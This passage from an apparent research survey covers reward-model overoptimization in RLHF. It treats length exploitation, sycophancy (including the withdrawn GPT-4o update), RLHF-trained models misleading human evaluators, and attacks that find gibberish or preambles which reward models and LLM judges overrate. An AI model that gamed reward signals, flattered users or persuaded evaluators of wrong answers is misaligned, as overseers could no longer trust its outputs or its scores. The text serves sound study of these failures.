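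The starting model would not have produced this whole template in any realistic number of samples. If a summary has about 50 tokens, 250 nats comes to 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 150 times as likely as before training. The policy probably built the template from pieces that each raised the score, like the suffix learned one token at a time in the earlier example. Slang, complaints and requests for help are common on Reddit, which may explain why the policy produced them rather than random characters.

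The researchers also tested their later reward models on summaries edited by hand. When an edit swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original 97.2 percent of the time. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the better version 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for human evaluators. These tests revealed a bias toward length, but they were not designed to find anything like the template.

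### The gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mapped this decline in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold-standard model's score.

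They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later decline. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and its gains are gone at four times the peak's divergence. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and its gains are gone at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted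 results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same improvement or the same damage. A change in the policy can add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score declined less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence.

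The researchers left the KL penalty out of most RL runs because it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did, though they warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to responses moving outside the range on which the proxy had trained. They did not expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the reward. The curves don't show what the policies wrote or reveal any error that the proxy shares with the gold model. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention one exploit from other experiments in the same setting, in which policies gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

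The curve that describes overoptimization in RL also fits direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that correcting for length did not remove overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies. They drew 8,192 responses per prompt from an instruction-tuned model, without training a policy, and either picked the response with the highest proxy score or reweighted them all. Every candidate was therefore an ordinary sample. The best gold score they could reach still grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. So a reward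 model's errors on ordinary text are enough to limit what optimization achieves, even if the policy never finds a strange string. In their theory, the safe KL budget also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as many would raise it by about 6 nats.

### Longer answers

Length is the exploit researchers have measured most thoroughly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (assistant dialogue).

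To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 98 percent of the gain came from longer answers. Other features accounted for 27 percent of the gain on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

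They then replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the learned reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64 percent with the length formula and 63 percent with the learned reward model. These annotators may have favored length. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent of WebGPT comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Training for length must therefore have changed the content too. Longer answers can also be more informative, so not all of the extra length was an exploit.

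Raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The reward gain fell to 0.20 points, and 85 percent of it still came from length. On RLCD, the stronger penalty did not shorten answers. The penalty could limit how far the policy moved but did not direct it toward better features.

The starting model wrote answers of many lengths, so training could pick up the length bias within the first few batches. By the end of training, the WebGPT answers barely overlapped in length with the starting model's. Reinforcing a variation that is common at first can therefore lead a policy to write responses that the starting model rarely produced.

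### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured it during RL against a reward model with 52 billion parameters. The policy increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's attitude and its answers to the user's beliefs, but its tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes the same work as finding that, in Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which response people chose.

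Reward models trained on such data tend to favor agreement, but the policy may have learned to agree before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. On opinion questions with two possible answers, the base models already sided with the user about 72 percent of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, they did so 80 to 92 percent of the time. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

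This is good evidence that sycophancy was common before preference training began, but weaker evidence that RL adds little. The preference stage used DPO or a similar method, so it didn't sample responses from a policy and train it to raise a reward model's score. One of the largest increases also came after that stage, when OLMo 3 went from 81.8 to 93.5 percent on the opinion questions by its final version. The later steps included RL with verifiable rewards.

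One of the three benchmarks counts how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that this count does not separate how strongly the objection moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Later training mostly changes the firmness, so the count can fall without the model becoming less deferential.

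The best-known production case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

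The model passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a run with the new signal removed, so the cause remains uncertain. If the explanation is right, a change in the mix of rewards increased the reward for a tendency the policy already had. A search for strings that the reward model overrates would probably have missed this tendency, because each agreeable reply looks normal and users often prefer it.

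### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

A policy can also exploit the people whose judgments define the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Answers to both can be checked automatically for correctness. The researchers recruited evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork and universities, and had them judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

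Their main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. They calculated it only over problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise just because RLHF fixed the obvious mistakes and left the difficult ones. The researchers conclude that on both tasks RLHF made the model better at convincing evaluators without a matching improvement in correctness.

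The starting model also gave wrong answers, so RLHF only had to make them more convincing. By definition, readers often miss this exploit. If human approval were the measure of quality, it would not count as a successful attack, because the reward model and the human evaluator make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold-model setup leaves out this kind of error.

### The spread of a rare word

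The published production case closest to a token-level exploit is ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which OpenAI traced in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

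OpenAI compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Later supervised fine-tuning used some of the policy's outputs as examples, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 picked up the habit too, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

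"Goblin" is an ordinary word that a playful prompt makes more likely, so the policy could easily sample it. One mention looks harmless, and the pattern becomes obvious only over many conversations. An attacker who inserted or swapped single words and watched the reward model's score could well have found this bias. OpenAI's audit made much the same comparison, but only after the habit had reached users.

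### Amplified habits and discovered strings

The exploits differ in how common they were before training and how easily a reader or an attacker could find them. The table's judgments about attacks are inferences, because the evidence comes from training and not from attacks on the same reward models.

| Exploit | In the reference policy's output | Would a reader notice? | Would a token-level attack reveal it? |
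|---|---|---|---|
| Template summaries | Pieces plausible, whole template almost absent | Immediately | Perhaps a similar weakness, probably not the same text |
| Longer answers | Common | Yes, though not always as a fault | Only if padding alone raises the score |
| Sycophancy | Common | Sometimes, more easily over many conversations | Unlikely |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Wrong answers present, less convincing | Often not | Unlikely |
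| Creature words | Uncommon but easy to sample | Over many conversations | Probably, by inserting words |

In most of these cases, training amplified biased behavior that the policy already showed or could easily sample. The template summaries are the clearest exception. Another training run also degenerated to an extreme, collapsing to empty reasoning openers, which are phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Overoptimization itself is not rare, and the ordinary RLHF baseline in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments also showed it.

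The optimal-policy formula helps explain why common habits appear first. Let $p$ be the share of responses with some habit, and $D$ their average reward advantage over the other responses. As the strength of optimization, $1/\beta$, increases, $p$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d(1/\beta)} = p(1-p)\,D$$

where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. A habit found in half of all responses, with an advantage of 0.1 points, starts growing at a rate of 0.025. A one-in-a-million string with an advantage of 10 points starts at 0.00001, which is 2,500 times slower. The string would still win with unlimited search, but developers may stop a real run before it ever appears.

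### Runs that developers discard

Policies may produce gibberish more often than published results show, because the final paper or product usually comes from the run that worked. Developers have good reason to stop a run once its outputs become unreadable. They can then lower the learning rate, raise the KL penalty or fix the reward model, and start again.

Some of this filtering is visible. Singhal and colleagues' main comparison omits the settings where training failed to raise the reward. Stiennon and colleagues printed their degenerate summaries in an appendix, and had those examples only because they deliberately optimized too hard. The DAPO team mentioned gibberish in overlong responses while explaining a change to their loss function.

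Even if gibberish and subtle biases were equally common in training, review before release could make gibberish look very rare. Suppose 10 percent of runs develop gibberish, another 10 percent develop a subtle bias, and reviewers catch 99 percent of the gibberish runs but only 20 percent of the biased ones. Among released models, subtle biases would outnumber gibberish by 80 to 1. These rates are invented, but OpenAI's two accounts fit the pattern. The sycophantic GPT-4o passed review because its replies were pleasant, and mentions of goblins spread because each one seemed harmless.

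Published examples can also exaggerate the exploits found in ordinary runs, because researchers who study overoptimization push policies further than most developers would and tend to publish striking results. Gibberish from a failed run is not always an exploit. A policy can break down because its updates were too large, and the reward model may score the result badly. The gibberish is an exploit only if it scored higher than the readable responses it replaced. Checking this requires the outputs and scores from abandoned runs, which developers rarely publish.

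## Gibberish that reward models score above good answers

Gibberish can score far above a good answer, even on a reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, trained a language model with GRPO to produce such text, using only the reward model's scores. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, a fixed mapping replaced the policy's tokens with others before the reward model scored the response. They call this the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack.

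### Two ways to scramble the policy's text

Language models represent text as a list of token numbers, and each model family has its own numbering. The first mapping, identity token mapping, keeps the policy's numbers but looks them up in another family's vocabulary. So when Qwen3-8B writes a sensible paragraph, a reward model built on Llama receives a jumble of unrelated words and fragments.

Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and Llama's about 128,000, so the researchers replaced every token ID beyond Llama's range with Llama's last ID, which belongs to a reserved placeholder that ordinary text never contains. More than 20,000 Qwen tokens turn into this placeholder, which gives the policy many ways to produce a token it would otherwise almost never write. The published example from this run repeats the placeholder many times.

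The second mapping, which the researchers added in a later, retitled revision of the paper, is a random permutation of the vocabulary that leaves certain special tokens in place. Each token maps to the same replacement throughout training, so the policy can learn which of its own sequences lead to high scores.

The rest of the training was conventional. The policy answered 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in batches of 64 prompts, with eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens per prompt. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$, and there was no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). In the original runs, ten passes over the prompts produced 800,000 responses.

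The test used 100 prompts from another dataset, NoveltyBench, which covers creative writing, factual knowledge, subjective questions and requests for something random. The trained policy answered each prompt eight times. The success rate is the share of those 800 responses that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

### Scores on two reward models

The researchers attacked two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

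| Text scored | Llama model, mean score | Llama model, success rate | Qwen model, mean score | Qwen model, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Identity token mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama model, the permutation attack's outputs scored an average of 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead means annotators would prefer GPT-5's answer about once in 200 billion comparisons. One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reward model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points and gave 43.75 to a string of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. Readers can immediately see that outputs like this are bad, so the disagreements between judges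 that complicate other attack studies matter little here.

The eight attack scores for each prompt hardly varied. With the identity mapping on the Llama model, the lowest averaged 32.16 and the highest 35.01. The test prompts also came from a different dataset than the training prompts. Both facts suggest that the policy learned one general pattern and adjusted it little to the question.

This could also explain most of the failures. In the permutation attack on the Qwen model, 57 of the 800 responses failed to beat GPT-5's answer, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight responses failed. GPT-5's answers to those six prompts may have scored unusually high.

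Random tokens scored poorly on both models, so the reward models don't overrate gibberish in general. High-scoring strings are rare even among nonsense, and the policy had to search for them. Before training, the permuted responses averaged −18.15 on the Llama model, well below random tokens. Even so, nine of the 800 permuted responses (1.125 percent) outscored GPT-5's answer, while no random string did. The permuted responses' scores must therefore have varied more, and GRPO learns from such variation.

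### The jump at full length

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a response is needed to get a high score from the reward model. They truncated the identity-mapping responses to the Llama model's test prompts at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated version. The shortest versions had negative average scores, and longer ones had modest positive scores. At 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, below GPT-5's 17.48. Including the last 256 tokens raised it above 30.

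The researchers conclude that these patterns earn extreme rewards only in long enough responses. However, cutting a response short also removes its ending. Reward models of this type usually compute the score from the network's state at the final token, so the last few tokens may matter much more than the total length. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or attaching the original ending to a shorter response, would show whether the length or the ending produces the extreme rewards.

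Despite the jump, the policy could have found the sequence gradually. The reward model scored complete responses during training, and the permutation attack's average score rose over the run. A shortened version of the final output scores badly, but an early policy's full-length output could earn a middling score that later training could improve on.

### What the mapping changes

The optimizer in this experiment is ordinary GRPO. The mapping changes which texts the policy can easily put in front of the reward model. Let $\Phi$ be the permutation, applied to each token. At the start of training, the reward model receives a text $z$ with probability

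$$q_0(z \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\big(\Phi^{-1}(z) \mid x\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ is the text that the policy must write for the reward model to receive $z$. A scrambled string therefore has the same starting probability as the fluent text it came from, and a good answer becomes about as improbable as gibberish normally is. In effect, this is normal GRPO training with a starting policy that writes scrambled text.

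A KL penalty would not have kept the text readable either. The permutation only relabels tokens, so it doesn't change the KL divergence between two policies. The penalty would have held the policy near its starting point, which is gibberish to the reward model and scores −18.15 on average.

The mapping also means that garbled responses are no longer compared with good answers, which may matter as much as making gibberish easy to sample. Suppose that in a normal run seven of eight responses are decent answers scoring 15 and the eighth is partly garbled and scores −5. GRPO gives the garbled response an advantage of −2.65 and makes it less likely. If the other seven are scrambled text scoring −18, the same garbled response gets an advantage of +2.65 and becomes more likely. With the mapping, the policy starts with lower scores than the high-scoring gibberish and can climb toward it in small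 steps, whereas a policy that starts with good answers would have to pass through worse scores to get there that way.

By the end of the permutation runs, the policy's text was probably no longer fluent even before the permutation was applied. The permutation always replaces a given token with the same other token, so the repeated strings in the final outputs must come from repeated strings in what the policy wrote. With $\beta$ at zero, GRPO could evidently move the policy far from ordinary prose, though it may do so less readily when ordinary prose earns a high score.

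### The control that is missing

Zhang and colleagues conclude that using reward models as optimization targets has a fundamental vulnerability. Part of this is well supported. High-scoring gibberish exists for two strong reward models, and a standard RL algorithm can find it from scores alone. A developer therefore can't assume that a search without access to the weights will fail to find such strings.

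The claim about training targets needs further evidence, because ordinary RLHF has no mapping that scrambles the policy's text. The paper reports no run without the mapping. The natural control would keep the same policies, reward models, prompts and settings, including $\beta = 0$, but have the reward model score the policy's original text.

If that run also ended in gibberish with scores around 40, the researchers' conclusion would hold for ordinary training without a KL penalty. If it settled on readable answers with inflated scores, that would mean the mapping had made the gibberish reachable. A run that stayed readable might still have found gibberish with more samples or a different seed, so the control would need several random seeds and at least as many samples as the attack. Adding a KL penalty to the unmapped run would then show whether the policy keeps producing gibberish after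 finding it.

A check that requires less compute would be to measure how likely the successful strings are under the unmapped starting policy, as Kwa and colleagues did for their attack on Starling. Their string had a negative log-probability of about 10 nats per token. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would total about 20,000 nats, and a 26-point advantage would offset the resulting penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0013. Repetitive strings could have a much lower total, since a language model assigns higher probability to a pattern as it repeats.

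The way the text reaches the reward model could also matter. In the original setup, the mapped token numbers went directly into the reward model. An ordinary pipeline converts the policy's tokens to text, then tokenizes that text for the reward model. This can regroup characters into different tokens, and some pipelines also remove special tokens, so a string built from placeholders might not reach the reward model intact.

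Ordinary policies, trained without such a mapping, can clearly exploit learned reward models. With no KL penalty, PPO in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) improved performance on a toy puzzle for the first 2,500 steps and then pushed it below the baseline. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), GRPO raised the scores that process reward models gave while accuracy stayed near zero. Neither experiment used the Skywork V2 models or shows whether ordinary policies can reach those models' high-scoring gibberish.

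### Searches with other limits on fluency

Two other studies limited the searched text in different ways. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every possible one-token answer to a question and ran a gradient-guided search for longer strings, without training a policy. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write preambles (instructions placed before a user's question) to raise the scores a judge gave another model's answers.

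| Study | What the search optimized | Fluency constraint | Highest-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A policy, by GRPO, with its tokens remapped before scoring | Fluent start, but scrambled before scoring; no KL penalty | Gibberish |
| Christian and colleagues, single tokens | Nothing trained; every token scored | None, apart from the one-token limit | Mostly fitting words |
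| Christian and colleagues, longer strings | The tokens themselves, guided by gradients | None, apart from a fixed length | Ungrammatical text, mostly on topic |
| Alazraki and colleagues | A preamble writer, by RL on the judge's score | Weak KL penalty on the preamble; an untrained model wrote the answer | Readable answers, some with unreadable preambles |

### Every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it can't miss a high-scoring one.

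Most of the highest-scoring tokens were sensible. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE", and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave its highest to "freedom". Code fragments were among the Llama model's lowest-scoring tokens. Some odd tokens also scored near the top, such as ".life" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012. "Sonder" and noncommittal replies like "depends" also scored well as answers to what the worst thing ever is, which makes them a mild case of text that scores well whatever the question.

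The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher. For the question about the best thing ever, this held in all ten models, but it remained significant in only two after they controlled for how positive each word was. For the worst thing ever, it held in seven models before the adjustment and eight after. A bias toward common words should be easy for a policy to exploit, because it favors text the reference policy already tends to write. The researchers suggest that it may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots, but they leave open how it interacts with a KL penalty.

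Some reward models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, apparently because such words are common in the rejected examples used for harmlessness training. A policy can exploit an underrated word only by learning to avoid it, which would be hard to notice in any one response.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Kwa and colleagues ran a faster version of this search on Starling. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a search for a three-token answer naming the greatest thing ever found two asterisks (which open bold text in Markdown), the word "LIFE" and a period. This answer scored 9.45, about twice the score of the best single token. Finding bold type and capitals doesn't require gradients, and an ordinary policy would probably discover the same bias within a few batches.

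When the search had more tokens, the results became ungrammatical but stayed on topic. One answer about the best thing ever, which praised "authentic Love" and ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", scored 9.68. Strings of code fragments scored as low as −16.97. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with strings full of code-like tokens scoring highest.

The two results are compatible because they come from different reward models, and Zhang and colleagues' responses were about a hundred times as long, which allows far more unusual combinations. The gradient search was a small demonstration on one model, and the published scores include no well-written answer for comparison. Still, it shows that a direct attack with full access to the weights and no fluency constraint does not always produce gibberish. On short answers, this reward model's biggest errors seem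 to concern emphasis and tone, which a policy could easily find.

### Unreadable preambles and readable answers

In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, one model wrote a preamble for each question, and a second model with fixed weights used that preamble to answer the question. Command R+, which never saw the preamble, scored the answer from 1 to 10. Only the preamble writer learned from the scores, and it could raise them only by changing the second model's answers.

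For each question, the preamble writer sampled two preambles, $p$ and $p'$, which led to answers with scores $R$ and $R'$. Training minimized

$$\left(R - R' - \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} - \log \frac{\pi(p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p')}\right]\right)^2$$

When each answer's score depends only on its preamble, the optimal policy of the usual KL-penalized objective makes this loss zero for every pair. The researchers chose $\beta = 0.03$ and noted that this low value prioritizes reward over fluency. At the optimum, one extra point from the judge would offset a log-probability 33 nats lower under the reference model.

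When given a question or a general instruction, the Command models wrote readable advice on how to structure an answer. The Llama 3.1 8B writer repeated broken phrases, and a version of it trained without seeing the question produced long runs of meaningless letters.

Readable preambles produced the largest gain, raising the score of Command R7B, the smallest answering model, from 7.29 to 7.93. The Llama preambles raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score only from 8.06 to 8.22. An average gain of 0.16 points would offset the penalty for about 5 nats at $\beta = 0.03$, and hundreds of random letters almost certainly add more nats than that. The penalized objective therefore doesn't explain why the Llama writer ended up producing random letters.

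The sampling temperature may be part of the explanation. During training, the researchers sampled preambles at a temperature of 4.0, which raises each token's probability to the power of one quarter before rescaling. If one token is normally 10,000 times as likely as another, at this temperature it is only 10 times as likely. Like the token mapping, this lets the policy produce many improbable strings. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the Command writers trained at the same temperature and their output stayed readable when they were given an instruction.

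It is also unclear whether the meaningless letters helped, because the paper reports no test with random letters as the preamble. If the answering model mostly ignored the letters, training on the judge's scores would have done little to make the preambles readable again. In that case, the gibberish would be a side effect of training, not an exploit.

The judge overrated the attacked answers. Expert annotators who didn't know which Command R7B answers came from the attack rated them 6.24 out of 10 with preambles and 6.22 without. Across the answering models, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions was 44.2 percent with the attack and 45.9 percent without. The researchers suspect that the judge rewarded layout, since the reasoning in the attacked answers was set out in clearly labelled paragraphs.

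These answers looked normal to readers as well. Annotators who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14 percent of the answers written with tuned preambles, compared with 12 percent of ordinary answers. They flagged 97 percent of the answers that contained a fixed four-word attack phrase added from earlier work. A filter that flags stretches of high perplexity missed 90 percent of the answers written with preambles and only 4 percent of those with the added phrase.

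## Fluent adversarial responses found by a trained attacker

A policy can also learn to attack a reward model in mostly readable text, without remapping its tokens. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, built a method called Adv-RM that uses reinforcement learning to train an ordinary chat model to write responses that one reward model scores well and another scores badly. They also trained policies on the score alone, well past the point of best performance. They used the same reward models for both, so the results are directly relevant to what a policy can reach.

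### The attacker's reward

An attacker that sees only a high score can't tell an overrated response from a good one. Adv-RM gets around this with a second reward model. Reward models trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order, tend to disagree most about unfamiliar text. If the target scores a response above average and the second model scores it very low, the target may well be wrong. The attacker's reward is

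$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the second model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the reference policy's responses to that prompt. The constant $C$ is a penalty meant to make missing the threshold worse than clearing it. (The appendix gives $C$ as −25, which in this formula would add 25 points to a failure, so one of the signs is probably a slip.)

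Two models can disagree about a good response if one scores it high and the other higher still, so rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough. The researchers therefore subtract the second model's score multiplied by a large weight $\lambda$, which they tuned among 8, 10 and 12. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A good answer that scores 3 on the target and 2.5 on the second model gives the attacker a reward of −22, while a bad answer that scores 0.5 and −3 gives it 30.5. Ordinary training on the target's score would favor the good answer.

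The attacker starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trains with RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The attack objective has no KL penalty, so only the fluent starting model and small updates keep the text close to ordinary prose.

A filter then keeps the responses that satisfy

$$R_1(x,y) > T(x) \quad \text{and} \quad Z\big(R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big) > 1.96$$

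where $Z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's responses. This relies on large disagreement being a sign of low quality, which the researchers checked against a gold model. Among the attacker's responses, disagreement and gold score had a correlation of −0.70. Among the reference policy's responses the correlation was −0.05, so at ordinary levels disagreement carries almost no information about quality.

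### Ordinary training on the same target

The synthetic experiment follows Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. The gold model, the Nemotron 70B reward model, labelled the preference data, and two 8-billion-parameter reward models learned from those labels in different orders. One was the target and the other was the second model. An attack meets the standard criterion if the target and the gold model rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. The strict criterion requires the adversarial response to score above average on the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model, both relative to the reference policy's responses.

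For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on the target's score alone. They trained it for 150 steps, and it performed best after 50. They also tried synonym swaps, rewrites in styles such as biblical prose, and answers borrowed from other prompts. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks over 128 prompts.

| Method | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
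|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimized policy | 8.31 | 2.85 | 7.59 | 1.34 |
| Synonym swaps | 9.57 | 0 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Style rewrites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers to other prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adv-RM | 99.31 | 92.91 | 100 | 100 |

A small part of Adv-RM's lead comes from selection, because the attacker wrote four responses per prompt and the researchers kept the one with the most disagreement. Without filtering, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 92.91 to 73.27 percent, still about 26 times the overoptimized policy's rate.

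The overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Its strict success rates suggest it had not deteriorated much. If gold scores are roughly normal, about 2.5 percent of the reference policy's responses fall below the strict cutoff. The overoptimized policy's rates, 2.85 and 1.34 percent with standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points, are not measurably higher. If its responses had worsened by half a standard deviation on average, with the same spread, about 7 percent would have fallen below the cutoff. So this baseline is a mild case of overoptimization, unlike the policies that wrote degenerate summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments.

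### Three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The second model was Nemotron 70B in two of the attacks and an in-house reward model in the third, where Nemotron 70B was the target. The ordinary policies trained for 240 steps, again three times the best number of steps.

The researchers had no gold model, so they used only the standard criterion. The table gives the percentage of successes as judged by four annotators and two language models. The annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced them, and the language models judged attacks on 128 prompts.

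| Target | Adv-RM, humans | Overoptimized, humans | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Overoptimized, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overoptimized, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 20 | 99 | 32 | 99 | 14 |
| Nemotron 70B | 83.01 | 23.64 | 71 | 7 | 24 | 3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 78.85 | 17.65 | 76 | 23 | 82 | 19 |

The judges disagree about how often each method succeeded, most of all on Nemotron 70B, but all of them counted at least three times as many successes for Adv-RM as for overoptimization. The samples are also large enough to support that result, since the standard errors for the human figures are at most about 6 points.

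By the human annotators' count, overoptimization through ordinary training succeeded around 20 percent of the time, while synonym swaps succeeded 19.61, 13.2 and 17.86 percent of the time on the three models. Sampling error could explain each of the differences between the two methods. Since similar responses can meet the standard criterion by chance, some of the 20 percent is probably ordinary error rather than something the policy learned to exploit.

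The attacker found a different flaw in each model. Skywork 27B gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Nemotron 70B rewarded long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded responses with no punctuation. The repeated prompts and unpunctuated responses are readable, unlike the strings that Zhang and colleagues' policy learned to produce through its token mapping. A chat model can easily copy a prompt, and once it has left out punctuation for a few sentences, it is likely to keep doing so.

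Attacks transferred weakly to Skywork 27B and not at all between the two Nemotron models, partly because of how the attacker was trained. When the researchers attacked Nemotron 340B, they rewarded responses that Nemotron 70B scored badly, so those responses were unlikely to fool Nemotron 70B as well.

### Why training on the score alone rarely arrived there

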